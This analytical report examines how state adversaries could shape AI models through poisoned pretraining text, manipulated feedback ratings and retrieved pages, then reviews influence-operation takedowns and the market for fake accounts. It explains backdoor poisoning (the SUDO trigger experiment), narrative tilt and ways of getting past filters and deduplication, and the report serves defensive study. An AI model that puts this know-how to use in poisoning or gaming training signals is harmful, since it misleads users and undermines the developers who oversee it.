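# Defending AI training data and feedback channels against state adversaries

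## How outside text and feedback reach an AI model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. They depend largely on other people's material: text from the web, ratings of the model's earlier answers, and pages the chatbot looks up while composing a reply. Anyone who can add to that material has some chance of changing the answers users later read, and governments that already spend money on shaping opinion have an obvious reason to try. A state adversary is a government, or a group working for one, with money, staff, patience, its own media and often legal power over other people's media.

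Outside material reaches a model through pretraining, feedback and retrieval. These routes differ in who can write to them, how soon the effect appears and how hard it is to undo.

### From a web page to a trained model

Before a news article can reach a model, it has to be found by a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves pages. Many developers use the free public archive of web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, which the crawler captured between 7 and 20 August. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, and the files went online four days after the crawl ended. Common Crawl releases a new archive almost every month and keeps a public register of publishers who have sent legal requests to opt out.

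The saved page is computer code that contains the article along with menus, advertisements and scripts. Extraction software removes these and keeps the running text, some of which may come from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted reader comments on pages from Common Crawl and found that 72 per cent of the comments remained after extraction. Advertisements did not, because Common Crawl saves each page before the scripts that fetch them have run.

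Most of what remains never reaches a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the whole data pipeline of its model Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these counts for the web part of its pretraining corpus (the very large body of text on which developers first train a model):

| Stage | What the developers removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nothing yet: 104 Common Crawl archives, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
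| Rule-based filtering | Blocklisted sites, very short or long pages, spam phrases, heavy repetition, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Copies that differ in a header or footer, say | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Boilerplate inside documents | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and mixing | Low-scoring text, and topics in oversupply | 3.15 billion |

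Removing duplicates limits the effect of publishing the same text in bulk. The Olmo 3 developers kept only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-identical ones, so an article posted on a hundred sites would count roughly once. Other corpora remove fewer duplicates. The widely used FineWeb, for example, removes them within each crawl but not across crawls. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. Rewording every copy, which is easy with a language model, would probably get past either method.

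Quality scoring is a weaker obstacle than its name suggests. The Olmo 3 classifier learned what "good" text looks like from examples that included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so it measures resemblance to those examples and cannot check claims. There is no obvious reason for a well-edited false account of a war to score lower than a well-edited true one. The Olmo 3 developers also repeated high-scoring documents in the final mix, which gives polished text extra weight. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that its developers fine-tuned language models to score each document on factual accuracy, among other things. It is doubtful that such a scorer can judge a contested political claim, since it learned about the world from much the same web.

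During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in a document. The training software compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the correct continuation more likely. After trillions of such steps, the article has influenced the parameters, but no one can locate its influence within them.

Almost anyone can send text down this route, including bloggers, commenters and news agencies, but getting it into a training corpus is harder. Graf and colleagues multiply the odds at each stage and estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a corpus like the one for Olmo 3.

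Text on the web can take months to reach a released model, and it can keep entering new models for years after a site's owner corrects it or takes it down. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a model published in April 2026 and trained on crawls up to October 2025, a gap of about six months. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the gap was about a year. Its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, so it would still have included a false sentence that editors deleted that April. *CuraWeb* (2026) presents a new training corpus assembled from archives going back to 2013.

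Undoing the effect is easy before training and difficult afterwards. A developer who distrusts a site can exclude it from the next corpus by adding its domain to a blocklist, but this doesn't remove copies of its text on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched millions of documents in a Chinese-language corpus to text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most of those documents came from domains that were not known government or news sites.

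Once a model has learned from contaminated text, the reliable way to remove the text's influence is to retrain the model without it, either from scratch or from a copy saved before the contamination. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this exact unlearning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and contrasts it with approximate methods, which adjust the finished model's parameters, cost less and offer weaker guarantees. Building the base model took more than 90 per cent of the computing for Olmo 3, so few developers would start again over one suspect domain, and they would more likely leave it out of the next model.

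### From a rating to further training

A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further. In the standard recipe, which NIST illustrates with OpenAI's early system InstructGPT, they first show the model examples of good answers. Then they collect preference data: people see two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. From these choices the developers train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. It usually treats the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as

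P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly.

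When a user asks a chatbot about a border dispute, dislikes the reply and presses the thumbs-down button, the company stores the rating with the conversation. It may later turn such ratings into a separate reward signal, used alongside signals for correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way. One rating has almost no effect, but a few thousand in the same direction might change the model's behaviour. Because a trained reward signal also applies to answers that nobody rated, a slant in the ratings can also affect answers to related questions.

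Anyone with an account can rate a consumer product's answers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, whereas data from business customers is excluded by default. Paid raters, whom developers or their contractors hire to compare answers, and people who write example answers contribute through the same route, and each has more influence on the model than an individual user.

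How quickly feedback reaches a model depends on the product. Some developers may gather ratings for months before a new round of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster process at the company Cursor, which releases new versions of its programming model as often as every five hours. Cursor watches how users respond to the model's edits, converts the responses into rewards, and checks each new version against a set of tests before releasing it. A manipulated signal could reach users of such a product on the same day, although Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and needs large batches to have any effect.

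Later training is quicker to repair than pretraining. A company can restore the previous version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours for the ChatGPT update, or discard the suspect batch of ratings and repeat the training. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, learning from example answers took about two days and the first full run of reinforcement learning took about five.

Both repairs depend on knowing which ratings to distrust, and privacy rules can interfere with that. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* states that the company separates feedback from user and customer identifiers before using it. This protects the people who give feedback, but unless the company screens accounts beforehand, it also makes it harder to remove everything that a ring of fake accounts submitted. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat is left out of future training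 but remains in training runs under way and in models already trained.

### From a page to a live answer

Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks about yesterday's election, the chatbot queries a search engine or a document collection, receives a few pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer based on that input. NIST therefore treats control over training data and control over the pages a model reads while running as separate attacker capabilities.

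Any publisher whose page ranks high enough in search results can reach a model this way, and ranking high is easiest on subjects with little other coverage. The page can affect answers as soon as the search index lists it, which for a news site can be the day of publication. The effect can also be strong. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and they moved most with the English-language outlets that governments aim at foreigners.

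The company can fix this equally fast by removing the domain from the index or telling the system to ignore it, and the next answer no longer draws on it. But a crawl may have collected the page in the meantime, in which case the page can still reach a model through pretraining.

### Poisoning, backdoors and narrative tilt

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change what the model does. The material can be web text, example answers or ratings. A page that misleads a chatbot through retrieval is not poisoning in this sense, because the model itself does not change.

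A poisoner may want a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to create one. Their models wrote normally until a prompt contained the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produced gibberish. A more harmful backdoor might make a model leak private data.

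Or the poisoner may want a narrative tilt, a general shift in a model's answers on a subject towards one party's account. The tilt has no trigger, so every user who asks about the subject gets the tilted answer. Waight and colleagues asked several versions of one open model, "Is China an autocracy?" The original answered yes. A version trained further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

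Planting a backdoor and tilting a model's political answers overlap in places. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries, and a political topic can serve as a very broad trigger. Still, evidence about one aim is a poor guide to the other. A backdoor stays hidden from a tester who does not know the trigger, while anyone can measure a tilt by asking the model questions, though the articles behind the tilt may be ordinary news. The two aims probably also require different numbers of documents. Almost nothing else in a corpus mentions an invented trigger, so a few hundred documents face little competition, whereas a claim about Crimea competes with everything else people have written about Crimea.

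### What a state has and what it lacks

A commercial spammer gives up or moves on when filters make spam unprofitable, but a government can run a network at a loss for years and rebuild it after a platform deletes most of it. That patience is useful for targeting pretraining, because a page may not affect a model until a year after it is posted.

States also own publishers. Li and colleagues observe that state media is typically free to read, plentiful and available in many languages. Text like this is among the easiest for a crawler to collect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a model for European languages, describes a Russian apparatus that spreads propaganda in dozens of languages. It includes the Pravda network, a group of websites that researchers suspect of publishing mainly for language models to absorb. Unlike spammers, states can also censor what others publish. Waight and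 colleagues describe how state coordination of the press fills the corpus with the government's text, while censorship removes the criticism that would have diluted it.

Intelligence services could also place or recruit someone at an AI company or at a contractor that supplies raters. They could direct large numbers of people to open accounts and rate answers.

Unless it has such an insider, a state cannot see the training process. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know which pages the crawler will take and has no access to the developer's code, data or model, and so can influence the model only indirectly and with no certainty of success. Anthropic similarly says that getting material into the training data at all has limited attackers more than the number of documents they need, and that a planted behaviour must then survive the later rounds of training. The attacker also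 has to act first, so the defender can inspect the corpus and the finished model once the planted documents can no longer be changed.

Attackers who plant text on the web for pretraining also struggle to learn whether it worked. A spammer knows within hours whether a message got past the filter, but these attackers wait six months or more for a new model, then have to work out whether a changed answer comes from their text or from one of many other changes. A state can partly overcome this problem by testing its text against the filters that open projects such as Olmo publish and by rehearsing the attack on its own models. The problem nearly disappears when a chatbot retrieves text from the web, because the attacker can query it the same day.

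### Influence that nobody aimed at a model

Much state text entered training corpora without any plan to influence AI. Governments scripted newspapers and jailed editors to manage their own citizens long before language models existed, and crawlers later collected the published text. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent", and they believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. They also distinguish it from a government's direct power to order an AI company on its own territory to change a model.

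Developers can seldom tell from a document whether its author meant to influence a model. The same press-agency article may serve a domestic audience, a foreign one and a future model at once, and its effect on the parameters does not depend on the author's intent. For a developer who wants balanced answers, the first remedy is therefore to find the text and reduce its weight, whether or not the influence was deliberate. Intent matters afterwards, because an adversary who is targeting the model will move the text to new domains, reword it and try again, while a ministry that never thought about language models will not react when a developer drops its newspaper from a corpus.

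## What platform takedown reports show about state influence operations

Social media companies, and more recently AI companies, publish reports on the state-linked networks they remove. These reports are the fullest public record of influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape public beliefs while hiding who is behind them. Most of the operations targeted human readers, but the reports are also relevant to AI training because a government trying to influence a model would probably use the same contractors, websites and fake institutions, and because they describe what operators do after their networks are removed.

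Facebook, now Meta, began reporting takedowns in 2017 with a case against Russia's Internet Research Agency, according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). By August 2026, the company had disrupted hundreds of influence operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) traces them to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14), and counts at least 135 countries as targets.

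Meta calls these cases coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks that rely on fake accounts to mislead people about who is speaking. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) separates them from lesser deceptions that the company handles routinely. Meta judges behaviour rather than content, so an account posing as an American breaks the rule even if it shares a true Reuters article. A state broadcaster that publishes a false story under its own name does not break it, so the takedown record leaves out openly published state media, which Li and colleagues counted by the million in FineWeb.

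### How an investigation runs

OpenAI and Meta both reported in August 2026 on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The case followed most of the usual steps.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began when OpenAI's investigators noticed ChatGPT users in Russia generating social media posts to promote the institute's website. Other investigations begin with a tip from police or outside researchers, or with an anomaly that automated systems detect, such as a batch of accounts that all start posting at once.

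Next, investigators look for links between accounts. A platform can compare login addresses, devices, phone numbers, payments and posting times, and competent operators try to hide each of these links. One Iranian network in Meta's report used proxy servers and clean devices, and a Russian one registered phone numbers that matched the countries its personas claimed to live in. Outside investigators have less evidence to work with. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators linked two sets of X accounts partly because both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. The investigators also found images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

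Takedown reports often do not attribute an operation to a government. The operators of the Burke accounts wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to hide signs of it. An article on the site called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", a slip that makes sense only as a machine translation of the Slavic word for traffic light. This evidence points to Russian speakers but not to an agency, and neither company named one. Contractors make attribution harder. Meta traced another network to freelancers in France and Spain who were probably working for Russian individuals. Attributions also change. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) reassigned a persistent Iranian operation to a group known as Endless Mayfly.

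The company then simultaneously removes everything it has linked, which is called a network takedown. If it deleted accounts one by one, the operators could work out which habits exposed them and move their audience to the remaining accounts. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and passed information to Meta, which removed 15 Facebook and Instagram accounts and nine pages. Neither company controlled the institute's website, which is the part of the operation a web crawler is most likely to collect.

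After a takedown, Meta shares indicators, such as the domain names an operation used, in a public repository and watches for the network's return. Domain names are the evidence an AI developer can use most directly, because someone who has only crawled text can't see login addresses, devices or payments. Meta reports that it filters content from known influence operations out of its training data, but it gives no figures for the amount of text removed or any effect on the models' answers.

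### Three operations under pressure

The table gives Meta's own counts for some removals of three long-running operations and their offshoots. The earlier figures come from Meta's announcements at the time. Followers are accounts that followed at least one of the network's pages or profiles, and some of these accounts were fake.

| Network and date of removal | Accounts | Pages | Facebook followers | Instagram followers |
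|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, April 2018 | 135 | 138 | 1.08 million | 493,000 |
| People linked to the agency, working through Ghana and Nigeria, March 2020 | 134 | 69 | 13,500 | 265,000 |
| People linked to the agency, "Peace Data", September 2020 | 13 | 2 | 14,000 | none listed |
| Doppelganger, September 2022 | 1,662 | 703 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Spamouflage, August 2023 | 7,719 | 954 | 560,000 | 870 |
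| Doppelganger offshoot aimed at the EU and Ukraine, 2026 | 14 | 7 | 1,300 | none listed |
| Doppelganger offshoot aimed at Armenia, 2026 | 38 | 13 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Doppelganger offshoot aimed at Moldova, the US and Africa, 2026 | 83 | 58 | 8,000 | 900 |

The number of accounts in an influence operation is a poor guide to the size of its audience. Doppelganger in 2022 had about twelve times as many accounts as the Internet Research Agency had in 2018, but less than half a per cent as many Facebook followers.

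The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its staff posed as Americans of various political camps and spent years building up pages. Facebook estimated that about 126 million people may have seen the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. It is unclear whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) took survey answers from a panel of American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and compared them with the posts those users could have seen from the agency's accounts. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

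After 2018, people linked to the agency worked through others. The 2020 network in Ghana and Nigeria employed local people, and the website Peace Data hired real freelance journalists who did not know who was paying them. In 2022, Meta removed a Russian troll farm called CyberFront Z, and ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* mentions individuals with ties to the agency's past activity. The agency closed in 2023, but its methods are still in use and some of its people are apparently still active. In 2026, Meta removed a Russian network with 64,600 Facebook followers and about $27,600 in advertising, and some of the people behind it had earlier been suspected of working with the agency.

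**Doppelganger** is named for its early method of copying the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and filling the copies with invented articles. Meta first reported it in September 2022 and later attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. The operators kept coming back, and in August 2024 the *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* by Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024) took seven pages to describe their latest changes.

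By late 2024 their Facebook advertisements had become crude. They were pictures with a few words, no link to a website and no attempt to gain followers. Meta's systems blocked most of them before anyone saw them. In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for over a month. They resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election, and went back to targeting France and Germany in late May.

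Meanwhile, the same contractors started smaller campaigns that looked different. The Social Design Agency ran fake local news brands with their own domains. ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, promoted a party and a billionaire before Armenia's election in June 2026. It also worked with a Russian public relations firm to run opinion polls with leading questions and advertise the results as statistics. In the United States, it placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that publish for a fee.

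Meta concludes that constant pressure lowers the quality of such campaigns and reduces their reach. That seems fair for Facebook, where the offshoots' audiences were tiny. But Meta also concedes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and the effect elsewhere may be less welcome. News sites and paid articles give a text crawler running prose, while a picture with a slogan gives it almost nothing. However, some of Doppelganger's links use geofencing, which shows the real page only to visitors from the target country, so a crawler on American servers could miss the propaganda.

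**Spamouflage**, also known as Dragonbridge, is a Chinese operation that the network analysis company Graphika named in 2019 because it hid political posts among spam. That August, Twitter disclosed 936 core accounts and suspended about 200,000 related accounts. In 2020 it disclosed another China-linked network of 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026). When Meta removed Spamouflage in 2023, it linked the operation to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement and found it on more than 50 platforms, as Calma reported in *Facebook cracks down on global disinformation campaign linked to law enforcement*. The 560,000 followers in the table are a poor measure of the operation's appeal, because the operators had apparently bought many of the pages from spammers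 who had gathered followers for other purposes.

The China-linked operation Spamouflage is still running. In October 2026, Graphika's *The #Americans* identified three sets of activity in which linked accounts posed as US voters before the midterm elections. One account appeared to replace an earlier one that had been removed. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, still described itself as a blog on Philippine culture. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026), Darren Linvill, who studies the operation at Clemson University, said it had no chance of tipping a real political conversation. He thinks it works better as a tool for harassing the Chinese diaspora into silence. If so, follower counts are the wrong measure of its effect, because they don't show whether critics have stopped writing.

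### What operators did with ChatGPT

OpenAI sees a different part of these operations, because operators sometimes paste their plans and office reports into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help discrediting the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, soon before she became prime minister. The model refused. Some weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

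The user's other reports describe what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". They mention 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of accounts and more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI could not confirm these numbers, which officials have reason to inflate when reporting to their superiors. However, OpenAI found posts and websites that matched several of the reports, including one site it had already linked to Spamouflage.

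The Takaichi campaign failed to attract much attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, most posts on X got no reaction, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI calls its evidence "likely incomplete" because, by the user's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

One tactic in the reports resembles an attack on a feedback channel. The operators claimed to have insulted the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into replying, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies to trigger automatic penalties. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not establish why. Meta calls this tactic mass reporting and defines it as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. State operators already know how to organise people and fake accounts to corrupt a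 signal that a company's software relies on. The reports contain no evidence that they have tried this on a chatbot's rating buttons.

OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single platform with no spread) to six. Most score one or two. The two Chinese clusters of June 2026, which posted about electricity prices near data centres and about US tariffs, scored one. The Burke Institute scored a low three. Its main accounts had few followers, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

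Then in October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which described two cases with much higher scores. A Russian group used a fake persona to run a research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did honest research and didn't know who employed them. The group also forged documents and audio. One fake recording claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the government denied it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) gives the operation's score as five. An Iranian operation, which scored four, invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real editors, who published or syndicated almost 100 of them in roughly a dozen outlets. One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted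 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

These cases show the limits of filtering training data by source. A blocklist would not include a legitimate magazine that an Iranian persona had fooled, and no test for machine-written text would flag research that a human employee wrote in good faith. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site and found that 34 were copies of real work, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Deduplication that keeps the latest copy, as Olmo 3's did, could keep the institute's version and drop the original. Meta reports that the operators also placed invented papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites, whose contents developers tend to regard as high-quality text.

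State influence operations now use AI routinely, though it seems to matter less than who posts the content. Every network in Meta's latest report used AI in some form. OpenAI observed that posts from a single AI-generated batch could receive tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending mainly on how popular the posting account was. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps produce text but does not solve the problem of getting it to people credibly. That limit is weaker for pretraining, where the text has to get past filters but needs no human audience.

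### What the counts leave out

Low engagement is the most common finding in these reports, and it is easy to misread because crawlers can save pages that few people view. Google's threat analysts reported that over 80 per cent of Dragonbridge's YouTube videos in 2022 had fewer than 100 views, and that nearly 95 per cent of the blogs they removed that December had ten views or fewer. The campaign failed as persuasion, but those blogs were public web pages full of text, and any that a crawler saved before Google removed them may still be in an archive, as some Doppelganger pages are in Common Crawl.

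Facebook and X restrict outside crawlers, so most of the accounts in the takedown counts probably contributed little to public web archives. Propaganda that few people read therefore doesn't necessarily fill training corpora. Meta, however, trains models on public posts from its own services, so its takedowns also protect its training data if they happen before engineers copy the posts. Other developers would need to know how many words an operation published on open websites, which takedown reports rarely give.

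The record also contains only operations that someone caught. Russia's lead over China in Meta's count may reflect where investigators looked, how careful the operators were, or how the company divides activity into networks. Chinese activity looks far larger by number of accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X announced in August 2026 that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI. X did not explain what the other accounts were for.

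Companies write these reports about themselves, and outsiders can check only parts of them. Meta decides which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in concluding that its defences work. OpenAI had a stake in its June 2026 cases because the operators were posting attacks on data centres and on the company itself. It nonetheless reported finding no evidence that the posts spread. OpenAI also sees only operators who use ChatGPT, and its own evidence suggests that Chinese teams mostly run Chinese models on their own computers. Meta now reports less often, and its index lists monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly ones, and half-yearly ones from December 2025.

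### Wikipedia as a target and a training source

Developers often train on a separate copy of Wikipedia, as Olmo 3's developers did, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Its main protection is that every change is public and any editor can reverse it within seconds. On the most contested subjects, including the war in Ukraine, English Wikipedia limits editing to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits. A few trusted volunteers can compare accounts' IP addresses to find one person using several accounts. Editors also decide together which sources are reliable, and in 2020 they ruled that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik were generally unfit to cite.

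These defences work better against vandals and newcomers than against patient insiders. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, banned seven users connected with a group of mainland Chinese editors and removed special powers from 12 others. It cited threats to other editors and the risk that a group could take control of part of the project, but did not publicly blame the Chinese government. In December 2022 it banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa for editing with a conflict of interest. Two advocacy groups, DAWN and SMEX, said the Saudi government had infiltrated the Arabic Wikipedia, but the foundation disputed their account. Paid staff had to investigate both cases privately, because trusted editors can abuse their position without making any edits that look like vandalism.

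State-linked material can also enter training data through citations. In 2025, researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found about 1,900 links to Pravda network sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Editors may have added many of them in good faith, since the sites look like ordinary news portals. Crawlers can collect the sentence a link supports even though the Pravda article itself is not on Wikipedia, and the footnote makes the sentence look checked. Smaller language editions are probably the most vulnerable, because they have fewer people to notice a bad source and there is less other training text in those languages to offset the material.

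### Who still passes on leads

Some early takedowns depended on tips from governments. The FBI alerted Facebook to suspicious accounts just before the 2018 midterm elections and again in the Peace Data case. Intelligence agencies can see an operator's messages, payments and offices, which platforms cannot, so their tips can expose a network whose accounts have no obvious links to each other.

The United States has since closed or cut most of the bodies that did this work. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. The State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal authority in December 2024, and the department closed its successor office in April 2025. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the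 Foreign Malign Influence Center. Stanford University had already wound down most of its Internet Observatory's work in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations.

Supporters of the cuts argue that these bodies pressed platforms to suppress Americans' lawful speech. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) rejects that charge. It contrasts officials' welcome for X's discovery of Chinese bots with the dismantling of the institutions that used to study such networks. DiResta is not neutral, having helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project at the centre of the dispute.

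The remaining sources of information are mostly private or European. Graphika and the Clemson researchers still publish, and AI companies have begun to supply leads, as OpenAI did in the Burke case. Of the nine case studies in Meta's August 2026 report, that is the only one in which Meta credits an outside tip. Meta credits no government in any of them, although a company might not disclose a government tip. Meta also still reports on disinformation in Europe under an EU code, most recently for the second half of 2025. The French government agency Viginum investigates foreign digital interference and publishes its findings. In February 2024 it exposed the network of sites now known as Pravda, which gave AI developers a list of domains to block.

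## What studies of spam and fake accounts show about defence at scale

Takedown reports cover only the operations that a company caught and chose to write about. Fake accounts, likes and comments are openly for sale, so researchers with a small budget can get around this limit by buying some and counting how many the platform has removed after a few weeks. The sellers mostly serve scammers and advertisers, but state operators and their contractors can use them too. The price of fake accounts also matters for AI training, because people generally need an account to rate a chatbot's answers.

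### What survives after a test purchase

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE), a research body in Riga, has made such purchases since 2019. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. They registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement for those posts from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered this engagement.

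The reported cost was €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. The same figure is also given as the cost of a separate advertising test, so one of the two may be an error, but payments to the ten sellers totalled a similar amount, about $230.

| Platform | Price of a fake account, euro cents | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 |
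|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% | 100% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok in 2025.)

On average the platforms removed 50 per cent of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024 and the highest rate in the series. This average gives every platform equal weight, and without the Russian network VKontakte it would be 43 per cent. Progress looks slower over the longer run. In its first test, in 2019, NATO StratCom COE spent €300 on about 54,000 items, and four in five were still online after four weeks. In 2025 the average share still online was a little over 70 per cent, for items that cost about half as much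 each, although the mix of platforms and items had changed.

VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but removed none of the engagement. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by banning a ring of fake users and keeping their ratings in the training data.

User reports achieved little. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5 per cent. TikTok removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers sent it but left the rest in place, which suggests it could recognise the activity but did not routinely look for it.

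Barriers to registration varied just as much. The researchers used software to open accounts on TikTok and YouTube without encountering a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. X and Instagram showed puzzles, which a paid solving service can get past. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. The researchers also bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements, which the platform's own systems deliver to real people. Spending €130 on advertising brought 206,234 views.

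These results describe cheap accounts sold in bulk, and a patient state operator would probably use better ones. The report includes an analysis by Cyabra, which sells detection software, of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra classed 22 per cent as fake and found that they wrote relevant replies under popular posts, whereas older bots had mostly promoted one another. Nobody bought these accounts as a test, so the 22 per cent figure depends on Cyabra's judgement of which profiles were fake.

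The purchased accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but hundreds of the Facebook accounts also followed pages that posted about Chinese military strength, including one that Facebook labels as Chinese state-controlled media. The pages' owners may have paid for followers, or the bots may have followed popular pages to look normal, so this doesn't establish that Beijing was a customer.

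### What a fake account costs

Many websites try to stop bulk registration by texting a code to the new user's phone. Sellers get around this by receiving the code on racks of SIM cards or virtual numbers and passing it to the buyer for a fee. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) built an index of the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 sellers, narrowed them to the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four of those at a time.

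The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost $4.93 with a Japanese phone number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but only $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. Across countries, the average price was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

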